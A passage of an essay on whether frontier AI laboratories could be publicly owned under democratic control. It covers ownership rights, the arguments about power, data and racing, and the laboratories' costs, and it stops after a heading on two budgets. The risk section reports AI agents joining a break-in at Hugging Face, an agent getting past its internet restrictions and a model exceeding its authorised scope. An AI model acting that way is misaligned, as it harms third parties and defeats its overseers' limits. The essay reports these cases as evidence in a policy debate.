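# Public Ownership of Frontier AI under Democratic Control: Feasibility, Investor Incentives and Who Could Pay

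## What public ownership and democratic control mean for an AI laboratory

Public ownership of frontier AI is the proposal that a state, or another body acting for the public, should own the most capable general-purpose AI systems or the organisations that build them. Nearly all of these organisations, known as frontier laboratories, are now private companies, of which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the best known. Until the mid-2010s, universities produced most of the notable models. In *Collective ownership of AI*, the political theorist Furendal (2024) attributes the shift to industry to cost, because bigger models trained on more data worked better and few outside industry could afford them. He cites estimates of about $900 to train Google's Transformer in 2017 and about $190 million to train its Gemini Ultra in 2023. In 2023, companies released 108 foundation models, the large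 models on which other applications run, and academia released 28.

By 2026 the idea had entered politics in very different versions. In July *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government* (Moon, 2026) relayed a Financial Times report that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was floating a plan for leading AI companies to give 5% of their equity to US sovereign funds. In October the journalist Ackerman (2026) called for nationalisation in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*. *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?* (Kalash, 2026) stretches that word to cover equity stakes, subsidies, export controls and national-security vetoes, and concludes that the nationalisation of AI has already begun. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* warns that the term can obscure as much as it clarifies, and the warning has some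 merit when the term is used this loosely. It helps to ask which assets each proposal concerns and which rights over them would change hands.

### What there is to own

Nobody can own AI in the broadest sense. Furendal observes that it is a set of mathematical and statistical methods, which are poor candidates even for intellectual property rights. Ownership makes sense only for the concrete things that people build with these methods. GPT-4, for example, is arguably OpenAI's property, and OpenAI can license its use as it sees fit.

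To build a model, a frontier laboratory usually starts by collecting an enormous amount of text, images and other data. It then trains the model on this data with many thousands of specialised chips, adjusting billions of numerical parameters until the model predicts the data well. After further tuning and testing, the laboratory sells access to the model, often charging by use. The assets used in this process are easier to separate than those of a railway.

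A model's trained parameters, or weights, are stored in a file. Anyone who has the file and enough chips can run the model, copy it or delete it. The laboratories keep the weights of their leading models secret, but developers of open-weight models let anyone download and run their models. These developers give up most of their power to exclude others, so a state that acquired title to such a model would gain rather little.

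Compute, the computing capacity for training, testing and running models, is a different sort of asset because laboratories lease much of it. Hoffman, Gold and Goswami (2026), in *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses*, reported $417 billion of future compute and infrastructure leases in Anthropic's October 26, 2026 filing for its stock-market listing. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts the company's total compute commitments at roughly $800 billion. A buyer of such a company would take over contracts and the payments due under them more than chips.

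Laboratories hold some of their data under licence and have copied much of the rest from the open internet. Copyright holders were suing several of them when Furendal wrote. Data are non-rival, meaning one firm's use does not stop another's, so a public laboratory could gather its own collection without taking anyone else's. Furendal argues, however, that the web will never again be as cheap to exploit as in the early 2020s.

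Staff and customers are assets only in a loose sense, because they can leave. Anthropic had more than 11,900 customers who each brought in at least $100,000 over the year to September 30, 2026, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus*. But the five largest supplied about a quarter of its revenue over the first nine months of 2026, so losing a few of them after a change of owner would hurt the company.

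*Ownership and Organizational Form* (Hansmann, 2006) describes a firm as an entity that can own assets in its own name and is the common party to contracts with investors, employees, suppliers and customers. This description fits an AI laboratory unusually well. A state that takes over the firm takes on all of its contracts at once, whereas taking only the weights gives it one working model that will soon be out of date, without the chips to run it or the people to make the next one.

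### Control rights and income rights

Hansmann defines a firm's owners as the people who hold both the right to control it and the right to take its net earnings. Control rights are the power to decide what happens to an asset where law and contract do not settle it. Income rights are the claim to whatever remains after the firm has paid its costs. In most firms the same people hold both, because people who control a firm but receive none of its earnings have little incentive to increase them.

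Economists disagree about whether ownership requires a right to the surplus as well as control. *The ownership of firms* (2018), a post on an economics blog, contrasts Hansmann's definition, which requires both, with the property-rights approach, which requires only control. Under Hansmann's definition a nonprofit has no owner, because nobody may take its surplus, whereas the property-rights approach treats whoever controls it as its owner.

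The line between the right to control property and the right to income from it is not perfectly sharp. Weithman (1995), reviewing an essay by the philosopher John Christman that rests on this distinction, gives the example of the right to run a business on one's own property. Running the business brings in income, but it is also a way of using the property, and so looks like control. The right to sell access to a model is of the same kind, since the seller sets a price and also decides who may use the system and for what. The state already shares in both rights. Furendal notes that tax law gives it part of the profits from any productive asset and safety law limits what the owner may do, so few assets are wholly private or wholly collective.

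Anthropic's share structure shows how far voting rights can be separated from economic rights. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a trust, run by financially disinterested trustees, whose Class T stock gives it the power to elect and remove a majority of the board but no economic rights. A single Class F share, held by a company that the seven co-founders formed, carries 50.1% of the votes on general matters, also without economic rights. Class N stock, held mostly by strategic business partners, has the same claim on earnings as ordinary Class A shares but almost no vote. Mowshowitz argues that this structure leaves the founders in charge because they and the employees can together overrule the trust.

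A government could in principle take any of these roles. If it held the partners' Class N stock, it would share in the income but have no say in decisions. If it held the trust's Class T stock, it would choose most of the board but receive no income.

### Democratic control

Moving rights to "the public" leaves open who decides on the public's behalf. Democratic control is the power of the people affected to set goals, oversee managers and stop decisions, either directly or through representatives they can remove. Furendal argues that democratic legitimacy requires representation and accountability, even if the interests of AI companies' decision-makers coincide with those of the population. He adds that "democratising AI" often means only giving everybody access to it. A free chatbot gives its users no say in what the laboratory builds next. The law requires Anthropic, as a public benefit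 corporation, to balance its stockholders' financial interests against the interests of the people its conduct affects, but those people lack democratic control because they cannot dismiss anyone.

Ownership and democratic control can each exist without the other:

| | Without democratic control | With democratic control |
|---|---|---|
| Private ownership | An ordinary private company | A private company whose prices and duties an elected government sets through a regulator |
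| Public ownership | A state company in an autocracy; a non-voting public stake | A public laboratory that answers to voters or their representatives |

The two entries in the lower left cell are there for different reasons. An autocratic state may hold every right over its laboratory, but a small political elite can use those rights for its own ends, as Furendal warns. A non-voting stake gives the public money but no say in decisions, even if the state that holds it is democratic. In the upper right cell, democratic control is partial. A regulator can forbid a product or cap a price, but it seldom chooses what the company's researchers work on.

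Even the lower right cell leaves open who counts as the people affected. Hansmann treats democratic governments as essentially a form of consumer cooperative, a firm whose customers own it. By that comparison, foreign users of a national AI laboratory would be customers but not owners. Furendal makes the same point about nationalising Silicon Valley's largest companies, which might empower Americans but would leave most of the world's population without influence.

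### The forms public ownership can take

A new public laboratory is an organisation that one or more governments set up and fund to train frontier models. The public holds both control and income rights over what it makes, and existing companies keep all their own rights. A public option is a publicly provided AI service that is available to everyone at a reasonable price and competes with private services without replacing them. The public holds both rights over the service but not necessarily over the underlying model, since an agency could run the service on an open-weight model or one it licenses.

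Other forms apply to companies that already exist. Full nationalisation transfers a company or its assets to the state, along with all control and income rights, with or without the owners' agreement. With a partial stake, the state or a public fund holds a share of a company's equity. It gains income rights in proportion to its stake, but it gains control rights only if its shares carry votes, and only to the extent of those votes. Governments can also gain control rights without a matching share of income. Kim, in *AI's power boom needs a public safeguard*, mentions proposals for golden shares, which would give governments a veto when public safety is in danger, alongside proposals for publicly held non-voting shares.

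The last two forms leave the shares with their existing owners. In a regulated utility, a public authority sets the company's prices, its duty to serve customers or other terms of business. No ownership right formally moves, but the law narrows the decisions left to the owner and may limit the profit. In soft nationalisation, the government gradually gains control rights over a company through contracts, rules and pressure, while the profits and losses stay with the shareholders.

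Campaigners often use a wider label, "public AI", that combines several of these. *National Security Case for AI* (2024) defines it as publicly owned and operated layers of the technology, such as cloud infrastructure, data and model development, plus utility-style regulation of the private industry. Schneier, Hubbard and Nazir adopt this definition in *Policy 101* and add that the public layers need political oversight and public participation. A government could start this programme by buying a data centre, without owning any model. Furendal's "collective ownership" is wider in a different way, because it includes worker cooperatives and employee share plans, which transfer rights to a laboratory's staff, a small part of the public.

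### Hard cases

A state fund that held 5% of a laboratory without votes, along the lines of Altman's reported plan, would be a thin form of public ownership, with a right to income but no control. Kalash favours something close to this: a ring-fenced fund, kept apart from the ministries that regulate or buy AI, with its votes capped or suspended. Even the income may be slow to arrive. Anthropic made an operating loss of $693 million in the first half of 2026, according to Financial Express, and does not expect to pay a dividend in the foreseeable future, according to Kahawatungu's *Anthropic S-1 IPO Filing*. For years, a fund's only gain might be a rise in the value of its shares. Kahawatungu also reports that 5% of Anthropic's shares will go to an "Anthropic Public Benefit Fund". That would be a public stake only if the people who run the fund act for the public and answer to it, which cannot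 be judged from its name.

A listed company that belongs to millions of pension savers is harder to classify. Furendal calls widely dispersed shareholding "in a sense, collective" and lists pension schemes that buy AI shares among the routes to collective ownership, but he says managers arguably hold the real control in such companies. Hansmann agrees that scattered shareholders may use their votes very feebly, but he still counts them as the owners because they keep the formal right to elect the board and the claim to earnings.

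A company owned by pension funds is private under the definitions used here, because savers hold their claims as individuals, in proportion to what they have put in, and people without a pension hold nothing. A pension fund that a state runs for all its citizens would be different. The case is no longer hypothetical. *I Actually Do Think It Was A Coup* (Day, 2026) reports that Anthropic priced its first public share sale, worth $81.3 billion, on November 18, 2026. Even if pension funds held every Class A share, they would have just under half of the general vote under the structure in the October filing, and the trust would still choose most of the board.

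The third case is a private company that the state can command. Early in 2026 the US Department of War clashed with Anthropic over military uses of its models. According to a summary of The Atlantic's reporting by Claw Times, a minor news site, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to invoke the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law that he reportedly suggested would let him force the company to hand over its technology. If he had that power, the shareholders would keep their income rights and the state would have final control over how the technology was used. The property-rights approach would treat the state as the owner. On Hansmann's definition, if the power were general enough, the company would have no owner, because nobody would hold both the income rights and the control rights.

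Whether a government's power to give a laboratory orders counts as regulation or public control depends on how wide the power is. A single order under a statute, which a court can review, is closer to regulation, while a standing power to give any order at any time is effectively public control. In a comment under *Soft nationalization*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, one of its writers observed that owning frontier AI is not the same as controlling it, and that the US government probably wants only certain types of control. For a power to give orders to amount to democratic control, legislators, courts or voters would have to be able to see the orders and stop them. It would not be enough that the official who holds the power serves an elected president.

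Three questions remain once the terms are defined. Can anyone build a publicly owned frontier laboratory and govern it democratically without ruining its work? Why would private investors resist, and does their resistance depend on whether they would lose control, income or both? Must governments pay for the laboratory, or could another owner act for the public?

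## The arguments for and against moving frontier AI out of private hands

Anyone who wants the public to own a frontier laboratory has to explain why private ownership under the law is not good enough. Furendal discusses four possible reasons, two about justice and two about democracy. The arguments from justice are that companies owe everybody a share of the proceeds because they trained their models on data that belong to everybody, and that governments need another source of money because automation may drain the taxes on wages that pay for the welfare state. The arguments from democracy are that everyone should have a say in decisions about AI because those decisions affect everyone, and that the owners of AI may become powerful enough to undermine democratic institutions. Furendal mentions only in passing the concern that AI could threaten human existence, but others treat danger as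 the main reason. Ackerman, for example, calls AI a weapon of mass destruction that oligarchs should not hold.

These reasons combine into three main arguments, which call for rather different remedies.

### The shared origin of the models

Senator Bernie Sanders based his bill for a public fund, which would take half the stock of the largest AI companies, mainly on this argument:

1. Frontier models owe much of their value to work that humanity produced together over generations.
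2. The companies used that work without permission or payment.
3. People who turn a shared resource into private wealth owe compensation to everyone who shares it.
4. The right compensation is part-ownership of the companies.

Sanders, in *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies* (2026), lists the books, songs, journalism, computer code and conversations that went into the models, and cites Altman's acknowledgement that they learned from our "collective experience, knowledge". But if the wrong is using this material without payment, the companies could correct it by buying licences. Furendal agrees that this would work for creators whose contribution is easy to identify, such as Greg Rutkowski, a digital artist whose style the image generators of 2022 often imitated. Adobe already pays people for short videos of everyday actions. If every laboratory paid for its data, its costs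 would rise but its ownership would not change.

Furendal replies that most data, unlike Rutkowski's pictures, are by-products of ordinary life online. One person's portion is worth almost nothing. Companies that help people sell their data typically earn them $5 to $15 a month. Many contributors also agreed to terms of service long before most people had heard of training data. The programming forum Stack Overflow began collecting its users' answers in 2008. It later sold AI developers access to them, and pointed to its terms when users complained. Furendal concludes that we should treat the data as a commons, in which case AI companies owe their debt to the public as a whole.

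Premise 3, about turning a shared resource into private wealth, fits land better than data, because data are non-rival, meaning that one developer's use leaves them available to others. Furendal offers his critics a metaphor for this, in which the developers have built a hydroelectric plant on a stream and own the electricity, but the water flows on. The developers have also put in labour by cleaning the data and paying people to correct the models. He replies that the stream is getting dirtier, because AI-generated text is filling the web and may ruin the news sites that used to pay for good writing. He may be right about the news sites, but models have become much more powerful since he wrote in 2024, so a shortage of fresh human text has not been much of a barrier so far.

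He adds that the companies' algorithms also build on knowledge inherited from earlier generations, which is equally true of medicines and cars. Thomas Paine argued in 1797 that private landowners owed everybody compensation, and proposed a grant for each person at the age of 21. The philosopher Philippe Van Parijs regards the taxes that fund a basic income as fees that producers pay for using what we have all inherited. Both arguments support taxing wealth in general rather than the shares of AI companies in particular.

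Sanders's models are Norway, which put its oil wealth into a fund now worth more than $2 trillion, and Alaska, whose fund pays each resident around $1,000 a year according to Prospect. In *Trump Opened the Door for Sanders's Sovereign Wealth Fund*, a post for the libertarian Cato Institute, DeHaven (2026) objects that both governments already owned or controlled the oil and minerals. No public body holds title to the text of the web. Where anybody does, it is an individual writer or publisher, so any payment would again be for licences. A defender of Sanders could still say that the public owned the knowledge and that governments failed to charge for it. An essay from the Hoover Institution adds that the value of AI, unlike that of oil, depends on continued innovation by private firms, so a government that takes their shares may reduce what the shares are worth. Norway and Alaska are good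 evidence that a state can manage this kind of wealth and share it out, but they do little to show that it has a claim to wealth from AI.

Even if the companies owe the public something, they could pay in cash. Nathan Sanders and Schneier (2026), in *Bernie Sanders’ AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good*, call taxation the standard way to share private rewards. They mention Senator Elizabeth Warren's proposed excise tax on the energy that data centres use, and a possible tax on tokens, the small units of text that a model processes. Furendal, whose commons argument holds that the companies owe compensation, concedes that a basic income or a capital grant might settle the debt.

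Furendal thinks a citizens' fund holding AI shares would be easier to defend politically than taxes as a way to support the welfare state. When machines replace workers, income tax revenue falls just as more people need support. A government could tax capital or land instead, but many people resent such taxes as a seizure of what is theirs. With a fund, displaced workers would receive dividends as owners. The debate over the Sanders plan gives some reason to doubt that this would be easier to defend, since Sanders himself describes the transfer as a one-time 50% tax and DeHaven calls it confiscation.

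Timing is perhaps a better reason to prefer shares. Anthropic was still making operating losses in the first half of 2026, so a profits tax would have raised little from it, even though investors already valued its stock very highly. But an energy tax also avoids this problem, since a laboratory uses electricity whether or not it makes a profit.

The hardest objection is about who should be paid. Sanders uses the "collective knowledge of humanity" to justify payments to Americans, but the people who wrote the training data live all over the world. If everyone contributed, the debt is large, but one country has a weak claim to all of it. Fortune (2026) reports that Canada, the UK, South Korea and Saudi Arabia, among others, have begun to plan AI-focused wealth funds. However much Canadians and Koreans contributed to the data, a fund in Ottawa or Seoul has no obvious way to get stock in a San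 Francisco company without buying it.

### Concentrated power

Furendal finds collective ownership most compelling as a defence against private power:

1. A handful of companies control frontier AI, and it could make their owners extraordinarily rich.
2. Wealth on that scale would give them enough political power to limit what voters and parliaments can decide.
3. Laws and taxes alone cannot prevent this, because companies that powerful can weaken the laws and taxes.
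4. Public ownership would bring the power under democratic control.

Thierer, writing for the R Street Institute in June 2026, rejects the idea that a small, fixed group of firms dominates AI. He describes AI as one of the most competitive technology sectors in history and notes that the public had not heard of some of today's leading firms a few years ago. Newcomers can clearly enter the field. But in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Ball, who wants private bodies to do most of the oversight, also assumes that a small number of firms build the frontier systems. Fierce competition among five or six companies can change which of them leads without spreading power much more widely.

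According to Furendal, wealth can turn into political power in two ways. Companies can lobby for laws that suit them, which is fairly easy to see. They can also limit a government's choices without lobbying, because they can move their capital elsewhere. A minister who wants to raise a tax may decide against it if she expects the company to respond by building its next data centre abroad. Politicians in poor regions already offer tax breaks to firms that promise jobs, and a company that owned the most productive technology in the economy could expect much better offers.

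If ordinary law can restrain such companies, the public does not need to own them for this purpose. The record of 2026 is mixed on whether it can. On June 2 President Trump signed an order for a voluntary federal review of frontier models before their release. Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026) reports that the order asks companies for a month of access to each model, down from 90 days in an earlier draft. According to Craig McDonogh, a consultant cited by the trade news site PPC Land, Trump put off signing the stricter draft after pushback from industry figures, including the venture capitalist David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI. The White House may have had other reasons. In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) urged the president to publish the still-confidential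 framework for these reviews.

Some states went further. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) describes a wave of state laws that require AI companies to publish safety plans and report critical incidents. Illinois also requires safety audits. If the companies did soften the federal order, they still failed to stop these laws. They have influence, but not yet the power Furendal fears. His claim is about a future in which they are much richer, so it is hard to test now, and legislators who wait for conclusive evidence may no longer be able to act on it.

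Furendal's other democratic argument, which does not depend on a forecast, draws on the political theorist Robert Dahl, who held that if democracy is justified in governing the state, it must also be justified in governing firms. People who have to live with a laboratory's decisions should therefore help to make them, even if the laboratory has little political influence. The usual reply is that they already do, by electing the politicians who pass laws and fund research. Dahl's principle also applies to banks and supermarkets. Furendal admits that it is general, but he thinks it matters more for AI. The argument will probably do little to persuade readers who do not already believe in economic democracy.

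The most serious objection to public ownership is that it would concentrate power further. DeHaven points out that the federal government already regulates AI companies, taxes them and buys from them. It can also investigate, sue and prosecute them. If it owned them too, it would have nearly every form of power over them. Thierer cites a warning from Sacks that nationalisation would speed up a merging of corporations and government that has already begun. He also cites Greg Lukianoff, who heads a free-speech organisation and fears that a government monopoly on advanced AI could distort "the production of knowledge itself".

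Opponents of public ownership can point to recent examples of government intervention in companies. According to Thierer, the Trump administration used its special stake in U.S. Steel to stop the company from closing an unprofitable plant in Illinois. An official with similar rights over an AI laboratory could demand changes to its models' answers about the president. Similar worries arose over the 1935 Social Security Act, which envisaged large reserves. According to the Hoover essay, Senator Arthur Vandenberg supported the programme but feared that investing the reserves in private companies would give Washington too much power. Many New Dealers shared his concern, and the resulting compromise allowed the reserves to be invested only in Treasury securities.

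Defenders of public ownership have three replies. First, private ownership does not keep the state out, as the Pentagon's reported threat to commandeer Anthropic's technology showed. Second, the executive branch need not be the owner. Furendal suggests board seats for civil society groups or for democratically run funds, and the board of Canada's public pension fund, whose members are chosen for expertise, appoints managers without ministers' involvement. It is hard to say whether such institutional barriers would hold against a determined president. Third, the objection is much stronger against a state monopoly than against a public option. In *Public AI as an Alternative to Corporate AI* (2024), Schneier argued for public models as a counterbalance to corporate ones. This would avoid a monopoly but leave the companies with most of the power that worried Furendal.

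Public stakes can also give companies influence over the state. Sanders and Schneier warn that a government with a large stake in AI companies would want their value to rise and so be tempted to remove regulations and suppress competition. They blame Norway's dependence on oil companies for its slowness on climate policy, and Prospect notes that Norway still licenses oil and gas projects in the Arctic. Prospect also suggests that Altman may consider giving up 5% of OpenAI worthwhile if it protects the company from regulation. Kalash, who favours small public stakes, agrees that they could give the companies political cover.

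Norway is weaker evidence than it seems, however. The state's income came from the oil itself, so it would have had a reason to keep drilling even if its fund had never bought a share in an oil company. Taxes create a similar interest. A government that came to rely on Warren's energy tax would lose revenue if data centres used less energy. Owning half of a company's stock would create the same kind of interest, but a much stronger one.

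### Risk and racing

The last argument is about incentives, and would apply even if AI companies were poor and politically weak:

1. A laboratory's owners keep most of the gains from moving fast, while outsiders bear part of the harm when something goes wrong.
2. Owners in this position take more risk than is good for everybody, and competition makes it worse, because a laboratory that slows down loses ground to its rivals.
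3. A public owner would take the outsiders' harm into account, since it answers to them.

Suppose that releasing a model early earns its owners G and benefits other people by B, but carries a probability p of an accident that costs L. If the owners pay only a share s of that cost, they can expect to gain from an early release whenever G is greater than s × p × L. For everyone together, the release is worthwhile only if G + B is greater than p × L. Say the owners would earn $2 billion, and there is a 5% chance of an accident costing $100 billion, of which they would pay a fifth. Their expected cost is $1 billion, so they release the model early. The expected cost to everyone is $5 billion, so the early release is a bad decision unless other people gain more than $3 billion from it.

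The numbers are invented, but they illustrate a point the argument tends to leave out, which is that outsiders also share in the benefits. The Hoover essay stresses that the leading companies' investments help thousands of other firms and their customers. If B is large enough, private laboratories may even be too cautious. The argument therefore works only if accidents are very harmful, or at least harmful compared with what the public loses by waiting a little longer for a better model.

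An incident in July 2026 offers a limited test of the argument. AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision, broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share open models, as Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) notes. The agents were OpenAI's, and the company was evaluating their hacking skills at the time. The evaluation organisation METR (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...*, found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. OpenAI ran the evaluation for its own purposes and another company suffered the break-in, which is the situation premise 1 describes. The incident gives much less support to premise 3, because a public laboratory would also have to test its agents' hacking skills, and nothing in the incident shows that it would contain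 them more securely.

OpenAI's next actions fit poorly with the argument that a private company will ignore harm to outsiders. It stopped part of the training of its latest models for two weeks, according to Axios in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). In September it paused further work on its most capable models after an agent in a training run got past its internet restrictions, the Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). Later that month it shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to Reuters in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

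OpenAI may have acted out of conscience, to protect its reputation, or because it feared the law. By October, Crowell & Moring could list private plaintiffs, state attorneys general, federal regulators and congressional committees that were pursuing AI developers more and more aggressively. To the extent that fear of the law led to the pauses, they suggest that legislators and courts can raise s without buying anything. But the first pause came only after an outsider had suffered, and OpenAI itself decided how long each one should last. The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra is the clearest evidence against the argument, because the company held it back before the public could use it.

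A democratic government answers to the people whom an accident at home would hurt, so it has a reason to consider losses that shareholders can ignore. But it does not answer to foreigners, who would bear much of the harm from a very large accident. It may also be racing other states. When Trump set up an interagency "Super Intelligence Force" in October 2026, the stated purpose was to ensure that "America continues to lead the World". A government may believe that its security depends on winning, which is a stronger reason to cut corners than the money a company would lose. Without an agreement between the rival states, public ownership could replace a commercial race with a military one.

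Public ownership could still slow the race among American laboratories. A fund that owned half of each one would gain little when one took customers from another, so it would have less reason to push them all to move quickly. The companies cannot easily agree to slow down on their own, because competitors who coordinate risk breaking antitrust law, and plaintiffs have already sued over an alleged agreement to "pace" AI development. But Congress could pass a statute allowing such agreements under supervision, without changing who owns the companies. A public option would not slow the race, since it would add another competitor.

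### Whether rules, audits and taxes would be enough

Most critics of public ownership favor other measures over the status quo. Thierer prefers broad taxes and generally applicable rules. Sanders and Schneier want an energy tax to raise revenue, a public option to give the public influence, and direct regulation. The critics' case depends on what such measures could achieve if governments took them seriously, which is hard to judge from the policies the United States had in place at the end of 2026.

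At the federal level, the main instrument was the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page document that Trump and the leaders of six companies signed on September 29. The companies promised four layers of protection: internal controls that monitor models during training and use, an internal team that checks those controls, an independent external auditor, and an independent committee of the board. The accord has no formal enforcement mechanism. Trump called it "morally binding", according to Baker Botts. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that at a meeting on December 3 the companies agreed to hire their auditors by the end of the year and to have minimum internal standards by January 31, 2027. In October Congress was still considering the FRONTIER Act, which includes many of the same principles.

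The Accord is therefore weak evidence either way. If it fails, that will show only that voluntary promises are not enough, and regulation could still be enough. Ball proposes a more ambitious design, in which the government would license several private bodies to certify frontier developers that meet a heightened standard of care. Certified companies would be protected from lawsuits over their customers' misuse of the models. In the terms of the example above, the bargain lowers s in exchange for making accidents less likely. It works only if the certifiers are strict, but companies could choose among competing certifiers. Ball recognizes that this could lead to a race to the bottom and includes safeguards against it.

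The debt for training data is the easiest problem to solve without public ownership, because taxes can raise the money. Risk is harder to deal with this way, but it can be done. If the law made owners pay for all the harm they caused, s would be 1 and they would have every reason to be careful, as long as the harm did not exceed what the company was worth. A catastrophe would exceed it, so the law would also need rules that apply before release. Power is the hardest problem, because the remedy depends on the same institutions that the companies are said to threaten. Furendal is right that better rules do not answer this worry if the companies can undo them. But a legislature would also have to approve public ownership, and the same companies would oppose it with far more money at stake, so if they could defeat regulation, they could probably defeat nationalisation too.

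### What ownership would add, and what it would cost

An owner with control rights can decide matters that rule-makers did not foresee. This power is more valuable in AI than in most industries. Ball notes that several legal definitions of a frontier model, based on measurable thresholds, did not cover the new "reasoning" models, which were plainly at the frontier. A regulator relying on such a definition has to wait for the law to change, whereas an owner can tell the laboratory to stop. A legislature could give the regulator emergency powers, but the broader these are, the more they resemble owning the control rights without having paid for them.

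Public ownership would also give the government inside information, though it is easy to exaggerate this benefit. Before a release, a public director would see test results and plans that a company prefers to keep to itself. Regulators and auditors can demand documents too, but they have to know what to ask for. However, a director can't learn from managers what the managers don't know. Hugging Face disclosed a breach on July 16, and according to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), OpenAI found only on July 20 that its agents were probably responsible.

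The simplest gain from public ownership is income. Dolan, in *Automatic for the people?* (2026), calculates that Washington's 10% stake in the chipmaker Intel grew from $10 billion to $50 billion in less than a year. Unlike tax receipts, share values rise and fall with the market's expectations, and Dolan notes that taxpayers would be exposed if the investments did badly.

These gains would come with the loss of a neutral regulator. DeHaven compares a government that owns shares in the companies it regulates to a referee with a financial stake in one of the teams. Regulators can favor companies even without owning shares in them. Thierer quotes the economist Alfred Kahn, who observed that commissions responsible for an industry come to identify the public interest with the companies they oversee. Ownership adds a financial motive to this tendency. It may also deter private investment and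 make the laboratory less efficient, and it gives the executive branch a new tool that it could abuse.

How the benefits of public ownership compare with its drawbacks depends on which rights the public acquires. Full control brings the power to stop a dangerous project, but also to censor a model. A small non-voting stake brings neither power. It would bring in some money and create a milder conflict of interest than full control would, but it would do almost nothing about concentrated power or reckless racing, which are the stronger reasons for public ownership.

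## The money, computers and staff a new public laboratory would need

A government that wants a public frontier laboratory can take over an existing company or build its own. Building one looks hopeless beside the spending figures reported in 2026. In February OpenAI gave investors a target of about $600 billion for compute (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*). Press reports in July put its plans to 2030 at $750 billion, and a July presentation that surfaced in September gave a figure of $856 billion. The company expected to burn through $278 billion in cash by 2030 (Shilov, 2026, *OpenAI projections point to a massive $278 billion cash burn through 2030*).

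These figures are planned spending, and they cover a product with about a billion users as well as the research behind it. A public laboratory could do the research and serve far fewer people. The saving would depend on how much of the money goes to serving users, which is much easier to see now that several AI companies have filed accounts with stock exchanges.

### Where a laboratory's money goes

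The best-known cost is the final training run, which produces the model that a company releases. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, an analysis for the research institute Epoch AI, estimate it with a simple formula:

cost = operations ÷ (peak operations per second × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

"Operations" are the arithmetic steps that the run requires. An H100, the Nvidia chip that analysts use as a standard unit, has a peak speed of about 9.89 × 10^14 operations per second. Utilisation is the share of that speed a laboratory achieves in practice. Denain and Wu assume utilisation of 15% to 35% for the main part of training, and a rental price of $1.50 to $3.00 per chip-hour.

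A training run of 10^27 operations, a round number chosen for illustration, would be nearly fifty times Epoch's estimate for GPT-4. At 30% utilisation and $2.50 per chip-hour, it would need about 940 million chip-hours and cost $2.3 billion. The extremes of the assumed ranges give $1.2 billion and $5.6 billion. A cluster of 100,000 H100s would take more than a year, so a laboratory that wanted to finish in a little over four months would need about 300,000.

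Final runs, however, are a small part of the research bill. Before starting one, a laboratory tests ideas at smaller scales, generates artificial training data and trains models that it never releases. Denain and Wu estimate that OpenAI spent $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024, of which 9.6% went on the final runs of models it released. They found similar proportions at two smaller Chinese companies that had just listed in Hong Kong. MiniMax spent $141 million over a year, 22.6% of it on final runs, and Z.ai spent $216 million, 12.3% of it on final runs. These figures cover only three companies and have wide margins of error, but the share is small at all three. They suggest that a government would need to budget roughly four to ten times the cost of the final runs to cover all of a laboratory's research compute.

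Research compute has grown quickly since then. Epoch AI projected that OpenAI would spend about $9 billion on it in 2025. At Anthropic, training, research and internal use of its models cost at least $5.93 billion in the first half of 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026).

A public laboratory would spend less than OpenAI on serving users, which means running the finished model each time somebody asks it something. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) cites media reports that OpenAI spent $16 billion on cloud compute in 2025. If $9 billion of that went on research, about $7 billion was left for everything else, presumably mostly serving. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* put OpenAI's total costs for the year at $34 billion, using accounts made public by a journalist rather than through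 a filing. On these figures, research compute was little more than a quarter of the total. The rest included staff, marketing and serving users, many of whom pay nothing.

Anthropic is a more awkward comparison, because serving customers is already a small part of its compute bill. It spent $2.38 billion on this in the first half of 2026, at most 27% of its compute spending, and at most another $640 million on free access. A copy of Anthropic with no users would still need about two thirds of the compute and would lose $16.3 billion of revenue. Anthropic keeps an estimated 85 cents of each dollar of revenue after paying to serve its customers, so the customers pay for most of the research. A public laboratory without customers would have a smaller budget than Anthropic but need a much larger subsidy.

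Users also provide corrections and preferences that help developers improve their models. *Position* (Tan, Vincent and colleagues, 2026), a paper arguing for public AI infrastructure, says that closed companies gain a compounding advantage by keeping this feedback to themselves. A laboratory that offered no service to the public would have to buy such data or pay people to produce it.

Salaries are the last large item. *Anthropic employee wages are now costing the AI giant over $100,000* (Hale, 2026) reports that Anthropic's staff of about 5,300 cost $1.711 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or roughly $1.3 million per person per year. About two thirds of that was stock, which leaves around $430,000 in cash.

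### Two budgets

A public laboratory could try to lead, or it could follow a few months behind. The two cost very different amounts.

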